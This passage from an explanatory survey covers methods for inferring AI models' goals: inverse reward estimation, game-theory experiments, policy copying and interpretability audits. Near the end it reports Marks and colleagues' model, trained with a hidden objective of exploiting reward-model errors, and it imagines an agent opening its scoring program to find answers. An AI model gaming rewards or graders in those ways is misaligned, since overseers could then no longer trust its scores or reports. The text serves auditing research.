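The result for the smaller model is encouraging. The larger model provides little evidence either way, because even the true reward hardly changed it. A more basic limitation is that the researchers knew the training was about toxicity and chose the sentences accordingly. For an unfamiliar model, they advise choosing prompts that capture the property of interest, so an auditor must already have some idea of what the model may be pursuing.

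Several of the same researchers went on to estimate a whole distribution of rewards. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compare two answers to the same prompt, $o^+$ from the trained model and $o^-$ from the model before training. If $\phi$ lists the features of an answer and $\theta$ their weights, they assume that the trained model's answer is the preferred one with probability

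$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,\theta\cdot[\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)]\big)}.$$

This is the quantal response formula for two options, with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$. The inferred reward ranked the pair correctly 75.2 per cent of the time for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 77.3 per cent for one with eight billion. For models trained to be helpful instead, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent. Some errors in the toxicity test were probably unavoidable, since the untrained models' answers were often harmless too.

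Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. The final distribution was much narrower than the distribution from a single round, with almost the same accuracy (75.2 against 76.0 per cent). They take this narrowing as evidence that less ambiguity remains. But their approximation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others, which can understate that uncertainty. In the earlier example, the data showed only that the weights on revenue and market share sum to 3. The approximation would estimate both weights at about 1.5 with little uncertainty, although 0 and 3 would fit the data equally well.

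Training a new model on the inferred reward is a better test. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluently, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. A reward can therefore be good enough to rank existing answers but still fail when a model searches for new answers that score highly.

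### Language models in games

Researchers have also had language models play the kinds of games studied in inverse game theory. In most of this work, the researchers already know the payoffs and study how the models respond to them.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt described an interrogation and stated the outcomes as penalties. They multiplied every penalty by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which does not change the equilibria. They also varied the language and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The models played 10,000 games in total.

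The first two columns of figures below give the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two give the "cooperative" players' rate minus the "selfish" players' rate, in percentage points. Stakes are small if no penalty exceeded 1.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Effect at small stakes | Effect at larger stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
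| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

A player with a stable utility function can still respond to the size of the stakes. If it makes graded mistakes, it takes more care when mistakes bring larger penalties. As the penalties grow, it will cooperate more if it expects its partner to return cooperation, and less if it expects betrayal. Grok's choices might fit the first case, since it mostly defected at tiny stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. But an observer would still have to explain why the pattern changes with the language of the prompt, and why the "selfish" players often cooperated more. Han and colleagues leave the second question open. In an interrogation, the word "cooperative" may have suggested a suspect who helps the police,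 which means betraying the partner.

Han and colleagues compare each player's moves with four simple strategies rather than trying to infer a utility function. The strategies are always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move (tit-for-tat), and repeat a move that went well but change one that went badly (win-stay, lose-shift). Most records matched none of the four exactly. Others matched several, because all of the strategies except always defect produce the same ten moves against a partner who always cooperates. Of the records labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6 per cent fitted no strategy exactly and got the label because tit-for-tat was the closest match. The researchers therefore describe the labels as resemblances.

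*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used this approach earlier. It comes from largely the same group, so the two studies are not independent evidence. The earlier study trained a classifier on artificial players that followed the four strategies, then applied it to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. It calls the results "behavioural intentions", but defines an intention as a rule that turns past moves into the next one, and states that such behaviour doesn't reflect genuine goals.

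The two studies also describe the same numbers differently. The later one treats them as penalties, and the earlier one calls them payoffs. If they were payoffs that players wanted to maximise, the option that both studies label "cooperation" would be defection. An observer who gets the sign of the payoffs wrong will misread the players' motives, even if she classifies their moves carefully.

These studies therefore show patterns of cooperation and some resemblance to known strategies. To infer a utility function, an experimenter would have to vary the relative sizes of the penalties, then check whether the trade-offs estimated from some games also explained the choices in others.

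### Copying a policy

Another aim is to reproduce a player's behavior without inferring its goals. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), language models had to reconstruct 75 hidden programs that other language models had written to play five games, including poker and a battle between robots. In each of five rounds, the model watched the hidden program play 20 opponents and could design up to five more opponents to provoke informative moves. It then submitted a program meant to behave the same way.

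The score compares the moves of the two programs in the same situations and gives partial credit for near misses, such as a poker bet of 90 chips instead of 100. The learners began with a simple working program. GPT-5, the best of the twelve learners, removed 72 per cent of the initial difference between this program and the hidden one, and the weakest removed 34 per cent. Even the strongest learners matched the hidden program almost perfectly in at most seven of the 75 cases. The results also depend on the tools and effort used. GPT-5.5's average remaining difference was 0.15 with basic tools and low effort, but 0.08 with better tools and high effort.

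Designing opponents helped less than one might expect. It reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average difference from 0.26 to 0.20 and GPT-5's from 0.16 to 0.15, but barely changed the results of two weaker models. Being free to experiment helps only if the observer can design a good experiment. GPT-5 designed an opponent that survived for a long time and so exposed the target to more varied situations, while weaker models often submitted opponents that stood still.

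Even imperfect copies were useful. Language models given a reconstructed program wrote better strategies against the original than models given only the rules, but worse ones than models given the original code. A player may only need to predict an opponent's moves. But a copy of the CoinRun agent that was accurate on the training levels would not show whether the agent's goal was the coin, and the copy might or might not go to the coin when it was moved. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that different programs can behave almost identically in the situations observed. The programs they reconstructed also never adapt or hide their strategies, as a real opponent might.

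### Looking inside the model

With an AI system, the observer can sometimes examine the network as well as its behaviour. The two reward studies do this in a limited way by using the language model's internal activity to describe each text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect which answers came from them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection based on uncertainty about the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, while detection based on the answer's toxicity scored 0.55 to 0.58. The comparison is a little unfair, since there is no reason to expect an irrelevant keyword to change an answer's toxicity. The result shows that internal activity can reveal an unfamiliar input, which is useful to an auditor but does not yet identify the model's goal.

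In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, including exploiting those models' errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not.

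The successful teams used tools that break the network's activity into recognisable features, but they also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour. The contest therefore shows that fuller access helped, but not how much of the benefit came from examining the network's internals. An auditor still has to interpret the features she finds. A feature that becomes active whenever a model flatters someone could be part of a goal, a habit or just a representation of flattery, and she would need to change the feature and watch the model's behaviour to find out which.

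An AI system's written reasoning is also evidence of its goals. Suppose an AI agent opens the program that scores its work. It may be looking for the answers or trying to learn how the scoring works, and its actions could be the same in both cases. Its written reasoning could show which purpose it had, but only if the reasons it wrote down were the ones that guided it.
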